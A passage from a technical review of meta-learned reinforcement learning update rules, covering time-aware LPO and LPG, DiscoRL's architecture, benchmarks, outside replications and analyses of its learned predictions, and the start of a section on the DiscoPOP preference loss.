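Jackson and colleagues studied how time-aware LPG affects agents. Policy entropy falls on a fixed schedule under LPG, but under the time-aware version it fell more slowly when the training budget was longer, usually to a similar final level. The policy's updates grew over training, and with longer budgets they were smaller on average and grew more slowly. A conventional learning-rate schedule shrinks updates over time, which may be one reason the hand-written schedule didn't help.

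For time-aware LPO, the team drew the same heat map that Lu and colleagues had used for LPO, at the start, middle and end of training. The two main features swap sides:

| Situation | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Bad action, already less likely (A < 0, r < 1) | Rollback: beyond some ratio, the update raises its probability again | The update keeps lowering its probability |
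| Good action, already more likely (A > 0, r > 1) | The update keeps raising its probability | Rollback: beyond some ratio, the update lowers its probability again |

The learned objective is optimistic at the start of training, like LPO, and Jackson and colleagues describe it as highly risk-averse at the end. Caution makes sense late in training, because an overestimated advantage can do lasting damage when few updates remain to correct it. However, Jackson and colleagues did not test whether late pessimism improves the final policy. One could test this by comparing final returns with and without n/N frozen at 0.5 for the second half of training.

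They also conclude from the maps that the rule maximises entropy early and minimises it late. Their reason is that the derivative is positive on average at the start, which encourages the agent to raise the probability of every action it samples, and negative on average at the end. This argument fails because probabilities must sum to 1. Suppose the old policy takes two actions with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and the objective adds a push of 0.3 to both. Raising the first probability to 0.909 raises its ratio by 0.01 and lowers the other ratio by 0.09. The gain is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.0027 and the loss is 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.09 = 0.0027, so the added push has no effect on average, and only differences in the push between actions can change the policy.

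The conclusion may still be right. Early in training, time-aware LPO limits how far probabilities can fall, which raised entropy in the clipping experiments on language models. Late in training, it limits how far they can rise, which lowered entropy in those experiments. But the team measured entropy only for time-aware LPG, so the claim about time-aware LPO is based only on the maps.

### Explaining a rule that moves

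A single heat map shows all of LPO, but time-aware LPO needs a separate map for each value of n/N, and Jackson and colleagues show three. Its first-layer weights move in a straight line, which makes abrupt changes between those maps less likely. This also partly builds the gradual shift from optimism to pessimism into the architecture, so a sudden switch in the last few updates would be hard to learn. If log N were also an input, each combination of elapsed fraction and budget would need its own map. Time-aware LPG has no such maps because its output depends on a whole sequence of steps.

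Jackson and colleagues did not distil either rule into a formula. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* describes an automated search for formulas that imitate learned networks, but the version of LPO it used had no time input. The formulas found for LPO trained agents about as well as the network did. The search failed on OPEN, a learned replacement for a standard optimiser such as Adam. In *Can Learned Optimization Make Reinforcement Learning Less Difficult?*, Goldie, Lu and colleagues (2024) followed Jackson and colleagues in giving OPEN the elapsed fraction of training, along with gradients, several running averages of them and measures of neuron activity. With so many inputs, the search produced simple, almost constant functions. It was not tried on LPG, because 20 steps with 19 inputs each would have required about 380 variables.

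Time-aware LPO has only three underlying quantities, r, A and n/N, so a readable formula seems within reach. One candidate is

f = (1 − n/N) · f_start + (n/N) · f_end,

where f_start is the formula of Discovered Policy Optimisation and f_end swaps its treatment of good and bad actions. A weighted average of two valid drift functions is also valid, so the theory would still apply. Whether agents would learn as well under this formula as under the network is an open question.

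FRODO may have no fixed target to imitate. Its meta-network changes after every five agent updates and learns separately on each game, so a plot of its target would describe only one game at one point in training. DiscoRL's meta-network poses a related difficulty because it carries memory from one update to the next, even when its weights are fixed. One could freeze FRODO's meta-network partway through a run and use it to train a new agent from scratch. If that agent learned as well as one with a changing meta-network, the frozen target would be worth plotting and distilling. If it learned worse, FRODO might need constant adjustment, or the frozen target might suit only an agent at that stage of training. Continuing to train the original agent with the frozen target would help distinguish these explanations, but Xu and colleagues report neither experiment.

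## DiscoRL (2025): how the learned rule works and how well it performs

Like LPG, DiscoRL trains agents to make predictions with no predefined meaning, and like time-aware LPG it can change its behaviour during an agent's lifetime, though it isn't told how far training has progressed. The biggest change is the scale of the search. Oh, Kemaev and colleagues at Google DeepMind (*Nature*, October 2025) ran it on complete video games instead of small grids, with more than a hundred agents learning in parallel. New agents trained with the rule scored higher on Atari than agents trained with any previously published hand-written rule. LPG and GROOVE had both fallen short of the best hand-written algorithms on those games.

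### What the agent outputs

A DiscoRL agent has five outputs. The sizes below come from *disco-torch*, an independent PyTorch implementation of the released rule. A is the number of available actions.

| Output | Size | Meaning | Origin of its target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy π(s) | A | Probability of each action | Meta-network |
| State prediction y(s) | 600 | Not preset | Meta-network |
| Action prediction z(s, a) | 600 per action | Not preset | Meta-network |
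| Action value q(s, a) | 601 per action | Expected return | Hand-written formula |
| Next-step policy p(s, a) | A per action | Policy in the state that follows action a | The agent's policy one step later |

The prediction vector y depends only on the state, like the standard value function V, and z depends on the state and action, like Q. An agent could store V and Q in these vectors, but it doesn't have to. The team supplied q and p separately so that the search could find new uses for y and z.

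The 601 numbers in q encode a single value. Each is the weight on one fixed point of a scale, and a value between two points splits its weight between them. If neighbouring points stand for 2 and 3, the value 2.3 becomes a weight of 0.7 on 2 and 0.3 on 3. The target for q comes from a variant of Retrace, a hand-written method that corrects returns observed under an older policy.

### From a stretch of play to targets

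The update rule is a neural network called the meta-network. In *disco-torch*, it processes stretches of 29 time steps. For each step, one small network compresses the 600 numbers of y to a single number, and another does the same for z. A third network reduces the information about each action to two numbers. It uses the same weights for every action, so the rule can handle 3 actions or 18. The meta-network also receives the rewards, episode ends and advantages. The agent computes the advantages from q, so the hand-written value function also influences how the policy learns.

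An LSTM, here called the trajectory LSTM, receives 27 numbers per step and processes the steps from last to first, as LPG's LSTM does. Rewards that arrive after step 29 can affect the targets only through bootstrapping.

At every step the LSTM produces 256 numbers. Two linear layers turn them into the targets ŷ and ẑ, and a further network scores each action to give the policy target π̂. The agent then lowers the loss

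L(θ) = E[ D(π̂, π) + D(ŷ, y) + D(ẑ, z) + D(q̂, q) + D(p̂, p) ],

where hats mark targets, which count as constants, and D(x̂, x) = Σ x̂ log(x̂/x) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

Ordinary policy gradients fit this form. In the two-action example from the background section, the probability of an action with advantage 0.4 rose from 0.5 to about 0.55. The target π̂ = (0.7, 0.3) produces the same step. The gradient of D with respect to the policy's two scores is the policy minus the target, so with a learning rate of 0.5 the chosen action's score rises by 0.5 × (0.7 − 0.5) = 0.1 and the other falls by 0.1.

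The rule has 754,778 parameters, according to Asystemoffields's *disco-103*, a published copy of the weights. Based on the layer sizes in *disco-torch*, the trajectory LSTM has about 291,000 of them, and the two layers that produce ŷ and ẑ together have about 308,000. The network is small by current standards but too large to read as a formula.

### Why the rule outputs targets

The team argues that a rule that outputs targets can express more algorithms, such as Q-learning, than a rule that outputs one loss. Suppose the estimate for the current action is q = 0.5, the highest estimate in the next state is q′ = 1.0, the reward is 0 and the discount factor is γ = 0.9. Q-learning moves q towards 0.9 and does not update q′.

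Now suppose the rule outputs the loss ½(0.9q′ − q)² and the agent follows its full gradient. With a learning rate of 0.1, q rises to 0.54 as before, but q′ falls from 1.0 to 0.964, because lowering q′ also reduces the error. The next state's estimate has changed only because the current state's estimate was poor.

Unless γ = 0, no smooth loss function of q and q′ has a gradient that gives the Q-learning update. Q-learning changes q in proportion to R + γq′ − q and leaves q′ unchanged. If both changes came from the gradient of one function, its mixed second derivatives would have to agree, so the change in q would vary with q′ at the same rate as the change in q′ varies with q. But the first rate is proportional to γ and the second is 0. Q-learning follows only part of a gradient, which is why researchers call it a semi-gradient method. A rule that outputs targets can produce this update,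 for example by giving 0.9 as the target for q and 1.0 as the target for q′.

The argument depends on whether the loss may treat part of its formula as a constant. DQN's loss and the losses that Co-Reyes and colleagues evolved do this, so each produces semi-gradients from a single loss. Targets that are probabilities also limit the size of an update. With an advantage of 4 in the two-action example, a policy-gradient step would be proportional to (2, −2), but even the most extreme target, (1, 0), gives only (0.5, −0.5). A meta-network can still represent the right direction by scaling all its steps down, and a higher learning rate can compensate.

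### Memory across updates

The trajectory LSTM resets its memory for each stretch of trajectory. A second, slower LSTM with 128 units keeps its memory across updates until the agent's training ends. At each update, it receives averages over the whole batch, compressed to 16 numbers. A linear layer converts the slower LSTM's state into 256 multipliers, one for each number the trajectory LSTM produces. Lowering a multiplier from 1 to 0.5 halves the corresponding number's effect on the targets.

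The same 29 steps of play can therefore produce different targets early and late in training. The slow LSTM isn't given the number of steps taken or the total budget, so any schedule it follows must depend on signs such as rising rewards or a more certain policy.

The developer of *disco-torch* attributes agents' slow start on Catch, the task with the paddle and falling pellet, to the slow LSTM warming up. Agents caught 12 per cent of pellets after 50 training steps, 18 per cent after 250, 95 per cent after 350 and all of them after 400. This curve is weak evidence for the developer's explanation, since many agents improve suddenly once their predictions become accurate enough to use. A better test would start a new agent with the slow LSTM's state copied from a trained agent and check whether the delay disappears.

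### Discovery on whole video games

The meta-network started with random weights, so the first agents trained under a random rule. The team improved the rule using meta-gradients computed through a sliding window of 20 agent updates, four times the length of LPG's window. As in LPG's search, the outer loop used an actor-critic method with its own value function. The finished rule works without that value function.

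Twenty updates are still a tiny part of an agent's lifetime. Jackson and colleagues found that time-aware LPG made poor use of information about training progress when its meta-gradients covered only five updates. DiscoRL's slow LSTM may have the same difficulty learning a schedule whose benefits come late, and good final scores don't rule this out.

During the search, each agent was replaced by a new one after a set lifetime. *GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026), a small-scale rerun of the procedure, gives these lifetimes as 20, 50, 100 or 200 million steps. Replacing agents exposes the rule to both new and experienced agents, and short lifetimes favour rules that train agents quickly.

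Games with large rewards could also dominate the search. Gaspard's version clips each agent's meta-gradient and rescales it with a separate Adam optimiser before averaging across agents. If two agents have meta-gradients of 100 and −1, a plain average is 49.5, and the second agent has almost no influence. After rescaling, the two count about equally. The *Nature* paper also adds two penalties to the outer objective, one for y and z becoming too certain too early and one for policy targets far from the agent's recent policy. LPG's search had needed similar terms.

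According to the reading notes *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms*, one of the two published rules, Disco57, came from 128 agents playing 57 Atari games on 1,024 TPUv3 cores for 64 hours. The other, Disco103, came from 206 agents, two for each of 103 environments, on 2,048 cores for 60 hours. Its environments were the Atari games, the 16 ProcGen games, whose levels vary at random, and the 30 three-dimensional tasks of DMLab-30. To save memory, the team stored only some intermediate results and recomputed the rest when needed.

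The best version of Disco57 appeared after about 600 million steps per game, equal to three ordinary training runs of 200 million steps. The team presents this as efficient compared with designing an algorithm by hand. The total across all 57 games is about 34.2 billion steps, which includes one search but not the experiments used to design the search.

### Benchmark results

Disco57 reached an interquartile mean of 13.86 on Atari. Each game's score is rescaled so that random play counts as 0 and a human tester as 1. The interquartile mean then discards the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. For scores of 0.2, 2, 4 and 100, it is 3, while the ordinary mean is about 27. Discarding the extremes keeps a few very high scores from dominating the average, but it also leaves out the games on which a method does worst.

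| Benchmark | Disco57 | Disco103 |
|---|---|---|
| Atari | Used in discovery; above all published rules | Used in discovery; about the same as Disco57 |
| ProcGen | New; above published methods | Used in discovery; better than Disco57 |
| Crafter, a survival game | New; competitive | New; human level |
| NetHack, a dungeon game | New; third on a 2021 competition's leaderboard | New; better than Disco57 |
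| Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle | New; below Disco103 | New; close to MuZero |

MuZero, the main comparison on several of these benchmarks, is an earlier DeepMind algorithm that learns a model of the game and plans with it. Disco57 beat MuZero on Atari and took less computing time to train an agent.

The Atari result is the most striking, but it is only moderate evidence that the rule generalises, because the search had optimised the rule on the same 57 games, even though the agents in the final test started from scratch. People have also developed many hand-written algorithms on Atari, so the comparison is fairer than it may look, though few of those algorithms had 34 billion steps of direct optimisation on the test games.

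ProcGen and NetHack are better tests for Disco57, which had never trained an agent on either. A single NetHack game can last for thousands of steps, and the levels change each time. Disco57 placed third on the NetHack leaderboard without the hand-made subtasks or extra rewards that specialised entries used. But the leaderboard was four years old by then, and a larger network or longer training could have contributed to the result. The *Nature* paper provides stronger evidence for the update rule by including a control, an agent trained with IMPALA in the same setting, which did much worse.

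Only Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban test Disco103's transfer to new benchmarks. Its gains over Disco57 on them are consistent with the claim by Oh and colleagues that a larger and more varied set of environments produces a better rule. But Disco103 also used more agents and almost twice the computation (122,880 core-hours compared with 65,536), so the comparison can't separate the effect of more varied environments from that of more computation.

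### Tests by other researchers in 2026

Google DeepMind's public code release, *DiscoRL* (2025), includes Disco103's weights and a program for repeating discovery, so other researchers can run the rule, although the company said it would not maintain the code. An early release of *disco-torch* reproduced the original's outputs to within about one millionth. Its developer also used the rule to train a tiny transformer, the type of network behind language models, to write increasing sequences of digits. The developer reports 86 per cent success on sequences of eight digits, but the example given falls from 6 to 5, so the measure probably allows some mistakes.

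Gaspard compared Disco103 with DQN on six familiar tasks, training five agents per method for 4 million steps each. The untrained rule in the last column is a meta-network with random weights.

| Task | Disco103 | DQN | Untrained rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −97 | −82 | −499 |
| Lunar lander | 94 | 188 | −185 |
| Breakout | 1.6 | 9.2 | 1.4 |
| Space Invaders | 220 | 297 | 150 |
| Q*bert | 874 | 409 | 161 |
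| Seaquest | 441 | 389 | 75 |

Disco103 beat DQN on two tasks and lost on four. On Breakout it was barely better than the untrained rule. These results are compatible with the published Atari scores, because Gaspard's agents used small networks, received the console's 128 bytes of memory instead of images, and trained for a much shorter time. The test also slightly favoured DQN, which always took its best action, while Disco103's agents sampled from their policies. The results suggest that, with a small network and limited compute, the rule is unlikely to beat DQN without further tuning.

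The main experiment in *GREMLIN* reran discovery from random weights, replacing video games with sixteen games whose dynamics and rewards came from random neural networks. After 224.8 million steps, less than 1 per cent of the experience used to discover Disco57, Gaspard froze the rule and trained new agents with it. They outperformed agents trained with the untrained rule on all 26 test games but outscored DQN on only one. The procedure can therefore find a rule that agents learn from, even when run outside DeepMind with limited training. Gaspard ran only one search, so it is unclear whether the rule is weak because of the games, the limited training or bad luck.

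Luo and Li (2026), in *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, tested Disco103 on teams whose members all keep learning, a setting that was not used to discover the rule. They compared it with MAPPO, a version of PPO for teams. In a navigation task, MAPPO was ahead after about 131,000 steps, but Disco103 was slightly ahead after about 1.05 million. Team scores can mislead because they also reflect the partner's learning, which accounted for most of one team's improvement in the short runs. That team, which included a Disco103 agent, improved by 1.07 points, but when the researchers paired the trained agent with its partner's original, untrained version, the pair scored 0.12 points below its starting level.

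In Overcooked, a cooperative kitchen game, MAPPO agents scored 18.49 with the partner they had trained with and 2.99 with unfamiliar partners. Disco103 agents scored 9.96 with unfamiliar partners. However, the reported differences imply that both kinds of agent did worse with unfamiliar partners than before training, MAPPO by 9.81 points and Disco103 by about 3.4. Luo and Li call several of their findings laws, which is too strong for results from a few simulated tasks. They acknowledge that the two systems differ in network width and in how they reuse experience, so the update rule may not explain the whole difference.

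### Which human ideas the search still needed

Oh and colleagues repeated the discovery process without q, without y and z, without p, and with toy environments in place of Atari. The *Nature* paper reports that each change led to weaker Atari agents than the complete system did.

The agent performs worse without y and z, which shows that the learned predictions help it. As with LPG's neural-network agents, they could help through the update rule or by improving the shared features.

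It is more surprising that removing q hurt performance, because y and z could represent both a state value and an action value, and LPG had found predictions close to a value function without being given one. In 2020, Oh and colleagues called it an open question whether a search could find alternatives to value functions and temporal-difference learning. Five years later, with far more computation, DiscoRL's search still did better when people supplied a value function and a formula for training it, so DiscoRL is less ambitious than LPG in this respect.

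However, removing q takes away both a useful extra training task for the agent's network and the advantages that the meta-network receives. To separate these effects, agents could keep training q without passing it to the meta-network. A drop in performance would show that the rule itself depends on the value function, while unchanged performance would mean that q helps mainly by improving the features the agent learns.

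The next-step policy p is also a human idea, though a less familiar one. It makes the agent predict how its behaviour will depend on the action it takes now, and the search did better with this prediction than without it.

The same architecture produced a weaker rule when trained on toy environments instead of Atari, so the training tasks strongly affect how well the rule performs, as GROOVE had suggested on a smaller scale.

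In a commentary on the work for *Nature*, machine-learning researcher Joel Lehman observes that the search space is broad but was built by people, so it excludes very different conceptions of reinforcement learning. The architecture supports this point, since every rule in the space moves the same five outputs towards targets and the agent always acts by sampling from its policy. The search could not have produced MuZero, which plans ahead before each move, an algorithm with separate policies for exploring and earning rewards, or a method for choosing which past experience an agent should store.

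The team concludes that automated methods which scale with data and computation may lead the design of reinforcement learning algorithms in the future. Their results support this for choosing targets within a framework that people have designed. The results give less reason to expect that a search could also find the framework, since discovery worked better when people supplied q and p than it did without either. A search that matched Disco57 without q would be better evidence for the team's broader conclusion than a higher Atari score.

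## DiscoRL: what its learned predictions contain

Removing the prediction vectors y and z from the discovery process led to weaker Atari agents, but that result doesn't show what the vectors predict or whether the update rule uses them. The *Nature* paper examines both questions for Disco57. Oh and colleagues write on the project's website that the predictions capture "novel semantics" and identify important features of upcoming events, such as large rewards and future policy entropy. Their experiments provide good evidence that the rule uses its predictions, at least in one game. The evidence that the predictions are novel is weaker, because predictions that people already know how to define could produce much the same results.

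### Confidence before rewards and decisions

The 600 categories of a prediction have no preset meaning, but the prediction can still be more or less confident, depending on how concentrated its probabilities are. The team measured this confidence with negative entropy and plotted it while agents played two games. In Ms Pacman, where the agent eats pellets in a maze and can sometimes catch the ghosts chasing it, confidence often rose before a large reward. In Breakout, where the agent bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks, confidence often rose before the policy strongly preferred one action.

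The Ms Pacman pattern would also appear if the agent were predicting its return in the usual way. Suppose the agent has a 50 per cent chance of catching a ghost when the ghost is far away and a 95 per cent chance when it is close. The entropy of a correct prediction falls from 0.69 to 0.20 nats as the agent approaches, so its confidence rises just before the reward. Hand-written methods that predict the whole distribution of returns could show the same rise.

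Breakout is more interesting because the event is a change in the agent's own behaviour. The choice of action hardly matters while the ball is far away, but one action becomes much better than the others as the ball nears the paddle. A prediction that sharpens before this point may contain information about the future policy. However, the agent is also about to gain or lose reward, so the prediction could reflect that instead, and the plot can't separate the two explanations.

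A prediction's confidence is also different from how much information it carries about the state. If a prediction is (0.51, 0.49) in one state and (0.49, 0.51) in another, it has almost no confidence in either, yet it identifies the state perfectly. A prediction that is always (1, 0) is fully confident but carries no information. In *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, Luo (2026) used the released rule, Disco103, and changed the scale on which the agent's value output q encodes numbers. The average prediction's spread fell from the equivalent of 2.2 categories to 1.5, while the score on the paddle game Catch stayed above 0.99 out of 1, so an output's spread can change considerably without visibly affecting what the agent learns.

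### What the outputs respond to in Beam Rider

In Beam Rider, the agent's ship shoots at approaching enemies. The team used gradients to measure how much a small change in each pixel would change each of the agent's outputs. The learned predictions were most sensitive to distant enemies, the policy to nearby ones, and the value to the scoreboard.

The maps support the idea that the predictions concern events beyond the next few actions, because distant enemies matter later. They also show that the predictions are not simply copies of the policy or the value. The value is sensitive to the scoreboard, possibly because the score indicates how far the game has progressed and therefore how much reward is still to come.

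But a gradient gives only the slope at the current image. If a policy already assigns an action a probability of 99.99 per cent because of a distant enemy, the slope of that probability with respect to the action's underlying score is only about 0.0001, and the enemy will hardly appear on the map. Erasing the enemy from the image and recomputing each output would be a better test. It could show that a prediction depends on the enemy, but not what it predicts about the enemy, because predictions of the enemy's arrival time, its value in points and the policy's future response would all depend on the same pixels.

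### Probes on ten Atari games

To measure what the learned predictions contain, the team collected data from agents on ten Atari games and trained small neural networks, called probes, to predict future policy entropy or future large-reward events. Each probe received the learned predictions (y and z), the policy or the value as input. The team scored entropy predictions by R², the share of the variation that the probe accounts for, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average. They scored large-reward predictions by accuracy. Probes given y and z did better on both tasks than probes given the policy or the value.

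This is stronger evidence than the plots because it covers more games and tests specific quantities. The entropy result is also informative. Current entropy can be computed exactly from the current policy, but future entropy depends on which states the agent will reach, so y and z must make some information about those states easier to recover.

The comparison still favours the learned predictions. A policy in an Atari game has at most 18 probabilities, while y alone has 600 numbers, and the team used larger probes for the larger vectors. With 100 hidden units, for example, a probe needs 60,000 weights in its first layer for 600 inputs but only 1,800 for 18, so the larger probe can represent more complicated relationships. Testing on new data guards against memorisation but doesn't remove these differences in input and probe size.

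An even larger vector could do well without having learned anything. All the outputs come from the same agent network, which has to process the image in detail to play the game. An extra, untrained output layer with 600 random weights per feature would usually preserve all the information in the features, as long as it had at least as many outputs as inputs, and a sufficiently flexible probe could recover that information. A useful control is therefore a probe of the same size on an untrained output of the same size. If y and z beat that control, the update rule has made information about the future easier to read. Otherwise, the result may reflect the agent's features more than the predictions.

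Accuracy on rare events also needs to be compared with a baseline. If only 5 per cent of moments precede a large reward, a probe that always predicts "no" is right 95 per cent of the time. High accuracy is therefore not meaningful by itself, though a difference in accuracy between two probes on the same data still is.

These results don't show that the update rule uses the decoded information. As in LPG, the LSTM receives only one compressed number from each vector, so a probe on all 600 numbers may decode information about future entropy that never affects a target. Probing the compressed numbers would be more relevant, and this is now possible for Disco103 because Google DeepMind released the weights.

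### Targets that depend on later predictions

To test the update rule directly, the team ran a perturbation experiment in which they changed the prediction z at a later time step and measured how much the target ẑ for an earlier step changed. The target changed substantially, which is evidence of bootstrapping.

The DiscoRL experiment is more convincing evidence of bootstrapping than the maps of LPG's predictions, where information about a reward could have travelled backwards through the LSTM without it. The experiment changes only the later prediction and keeps the rewards the same, so any change in the earlier target must come from that prediction.

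The size of the effect at different distances could also help identify the rule. With a discount of γ = 0.9, a hand-written five-step target would change by 0.59 for each unit added to the value at step five, and would not change with the values at other steps. A TD(λ) target with λ = 0.9 would change with the value at every later step, by 0.09 per unit at one step ahead, 0.039 at five and 0.014 at ten. A similar decline in DiscoRL would suggest that its rule also averages over many horizons.

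The comparison must include the sign of the effect as well as its size. If the later prediction rises by 1, a target that rises by 0.9 and one that falls by 0.9 both use bootstrapping, but only the first behaves like a discounted value. The comparison must also test whether doubling the perturbation doubles the effect, as it does in TD(λ), and whether the effect is the same in different states. These measurements would show how the target is constructed, but not whether it helps agents learn.

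### Removing the predictions from the finished rule

The team tested whether the predictions y and z help agents on Ms Pacman by setting those inputs of the meta-network to zero. When the inputs were zero only for computing the targets of y and z, which prevents bootstrapping but still lets the policy target use the predictions, agents did substantially worse. They did worse still when the inputs were zero for every target, including the policy's.

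The additional drop is the best evidence that the rule uses its predictions to improve the policy. In both conditions, the agent keeps y and z as outputs and trains them, so they can still improve its shared features. The conditions differ in whether the policy target has access to y and z. If the predictions helped only by improving the features, removing that access should make no difference.

This experiment needed no new search, unlike the LPG-V comparison and MetaGenRL's ablations, so the rule stays the same except for the missing inputs. It is also stronger evidence than the probes because it changes how agents learn.

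Setting a prediction to zero can do more than remove information. Suppose a rule updates the policy in proportion to G − y, where the return G averages 10 and y varies between 9 and 11. Setting y to zero raises G − y by about 10, so the rule would make almost every action the agent tries more likely. The agent would do badly even if the variation in y had been useless. Replacing y with its average, 10, would remove the information without this side effect. Swapping in the prediction from a randomly chosen state would instead keep the inputs realistic but make them wrong. If Disco57 did just as badly under these replacements, that would show that the information in the predictions matters.

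Results from one game show that the rule can depend on its predictions, but not how often or how much it does. Ms Pacman may be a favourable case, since it is also the game where confidence rose before large rewards. In a game with frequent, immediate rewards, the rule might need little beyond the advantages computed from q.

### Experiments on the released rule

Outside researchers can't repeat these analyses on Disco57 because only Disco103's weights are public. The two rules have the same architecture, but their predictions could have different meanings because the rules came from different searches.

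Luo's audit of Disco103 includes one experiment on the predictions. Luo trained agents on Catch with and without the losses for y, z and the next-step policy p, using 18 random seeds per condition. Halfway through training, Luo left the game unchanged, reversed the effects of the actions or moved the reward. The table gives the average score over the second half of training, where 0 is random play and 1 is perfect.

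| Grid | Change at halfway | All losses | Without losses for y, z and p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 8 | None | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| 8 × 8 | Actions reversed | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| 8 × 8 | Reward moved | 0.52 | 0.65 |
| 16 × 16 | None | 0.96 | 0.05 |
| 16 × 16 | Actions reversed | 0.42 | 0.04 |
| 16 × 16 | Reward moved | 0.42 | 0.17 |

On the small grid, agents can learn the game with only the policy and q losses. On the large one, agents without the other losses barely do better than random play. The delay before the reward is probably not the only reason. If the pellet falls one row per step, as in the usual version of Catch, it lands after about 15 steps on the large grid. The meta-network processes 29 steps at a time, so most actions are in the same stretch as the reward that follows them.

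The experiment shows that at least one of the three losses can be essential, but it doesn't identify which. It also removes two possible benefits at once, because the shared features lose part of their training and the meta-network receives untrained values of y and z. The zeroing experiment on Ms Pacman separates these effects better. Repeating it on the large Catch grid, with y, z and p tested separately, would take little compute and show whether the dependence extends to a very different game.

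After a change on the small grid, agents without the losses recovered somewhat faster, most clearly when the reward moved. One possible explanation is that the learned predictions are wrong after the change, and the rule keeps using them until they are corrected. Another is that with fewer losses training the same network, their updates interfere less with each other. If outdated predictions are the cause, resetting only the output layers for y and z when the change happens should speed up recovery.

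Luo and Li also switched off Disco103's auxiliary loss in their experiments on teams, which lowered policy entropy by 0.228 and made the policy's gradients larger. Luo and Li conclude that the predictions help prevent the policy from becoming certain too early. This is plausible, but the effect could come from better features, the policy target or both.

Their account of what the predictions contain is harder to accept. They report that the 600-category prediction had an entropy of about 8.485 throughout training, close to their stated maximum, and infer that it had lost most of its detail. But a distribution over 600 categories has an entropy of at most ln 600, or about 6.40, so 8.485 can't be the entropy of one such distribution. Even a correct measurement near the maximum wouldn't prove that the prediction was uninformative, as the example with 0.51 and 0.49 shows.

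Testing Disco103 on the games in the original analysis is difficult with a small budget. Luo tried the Atari game Pong, but none of 30 runs improved by even two points over its starting level. Because the agents hadn't learned to play, there was little use in testing which predictions they depended on.

### Why the same experience can give different targets

The slow LSTM makes the predictions harder to interpret. Its memory affects their targets, so their meaning can depend on the agent's training history. Luo studied this memory by multiplying all the rewards in Catch by factors from 0.001 to 1,000, with 12 seeds for each factor.

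By the end of training, differences between reward scales accounted for about 99 per cent of the variation in the slow LSTM's state, so one could read the approximate size of the rewards from it. The rule also depends on this state when rewards are small. With rewards multiplied by 0.001, agents scored 0.83 normally and 0.004 when Luo reset the state to zero after every update. With ordinary rewards, they scored 0.994 normally and 0.991 with the resets, so the state made almost no difference on this simple task.

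Luo then copied memory from other agents, which avoids the problem with zeros. New agents with tiny rewards scored 0.93 when Luo fixed their memory to a state from an agent trained with equally tiny rewards, but 0.02 when the state came from an agent whose rewards were a million times larger. Both states came from trained agents, so the difference in scores must come from what the states contain. When Luo copied the mismatched state only once and let it change afterwards, agents averaged 0.53, so they could partly recover from the wrong memory.

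These results give limited support to the idea that the slow LSTM needs time to warm up. With tiny rewards, agents that started with a suitable memory scored 0.90 and those that started without one scored 0.68, but the uncertainty ranges overlap widely. Luo did not run this comparison with ordinary rewards, where the developer of *disco-torch* had noticed the slow start.

Luo also tested which directions in the memory affect learning. Two directions contain nearly all the variation, but in a small exploratory experiment on individual directions, none of eight comparisons showed a clear effect. The memory as a whole contains the reward scale and affects learning, but it has not been shown that the rule uses the two directions that vary most. Because the memory affects learning, any equation for the targets of y and z would need to include the state of the slow LSTM, and any experiment on what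 y and z mean should hold that state fixed.

### A new kind of prediction or a mixture of known ones

Nobody has published an equation for the values y and z converge to, or an explanation of how the policy target combines them with rewards and advantages. There is also no short formula that can replace the meta-network, although there is one for LPO. The published results could therefore mean either that the search found a kind of prediction people had not thought of, or that y and z combine familiar quantities that the agent's other outputs happen not to provide.

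The second view can explain more than it might seem. Luo's version of Disco103 uses a discount of 0.997 for q, so a reward 100 steps away keeps 74 per cent of its weight. Another value function with a discount of 0.9 would be much better than q at predicting large rewards in the near future and would respond more to approaching enemies than to how much of the game remains.

Future policy entropy is a familiar quantity too. In maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, an established family of hand-written methods, the agent predicts

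V(s) = E[ Σ γ^k · (R_k + α · H_k) ],

where R_k is the reward k steps later, H_k is the policy's entropy at that step and α sets the weight of the entropy. An agent that predicted the two sums separately, at a moderate discount, would contain information about both quantities that the probes recovered. It would also bootstrap, and zeroing those predictions could slow learning if the update rule used them. Such an agent might still differ from DiscoRL in many ways, but none of the published tests clearly rules it out.

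In a small environment, one could directly compare Disco103's predictions with value and future entropy. The agent's outputs would be stored in a table, and Disco103 would update y and z until they stop changing, with the policy and the slow LSTM's state held fixed. If all rewards are zero but the policy is more certain in some states than in others, an ordinary value function will converge to the same value in every state, while predictions of future entropy will still differ. If the policy is equally random in every state and only the rewards vary, the values will differ and the entropy predictions will not. Any differences in y and z that remain with no rewards and a uniform policy would have to come from something else, such as the time until the episode ends. The predictions might also never settle, in which case it would be wrong to describe them as fixed quantities.

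A substitution experiment could then test whether the familiar quantities are enough. Researchers would fit a formula that predicts the compressed versions of y and z from values at several discounts, future policy entropy and the time to the next reward. They would train new agents, feeding the meta-network the formula's output in place of the agents' own predictions. If these agents learned as well as before on tasks not used for fitting, a mixture of known predictions would be sufficient on those tasks. If they learned more slowly, researchers could look for something new in the part that the formula missed.

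Training a probe on one game and testing it on another would also help. All agents receive their targets from the same meta-network, so a category could have the same meaning in every game. If a probe for future entropy transferred from Ms Pacman to Breakout without retraining, that would suggest that the predictions encode future entropy the same way in both games. If the probe had to be retrained for each game, the predictions might still be useful, but a single description of what they mean would be much harder to defend.

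## DiscoPOP (2024): a preference loss written by a language model

Unlike DiscoRL's meta-network, DiscoPOP was a one-line formula from the start. In *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models*, Lu, Holt and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 to write code for losses that train other language models on human preferences, and they singled out DiscoPOP from the results. The loss is easy to plot, and the plot shows that at the start of training it pushes the model towards the answers people rejected. Models trained with it are still about as good as those trained with the standard loss, and possibly better, so it is an open question whether the strange shape helps, does harm or makes no difference.

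### Training on preference pairs

A preference pair is a prompt with two answers, one of which a human or automated judge preferred. Training starts from a language model that can already follow instructions, and a frozen copy of it serves as the reference model. For each pair, the log-ratio difference ρ measures how much more the trained model has raised the preferred answer than the rejected one:

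ρ = log( π(preferred) / π_ref(preferred) ) − log( π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected) ).

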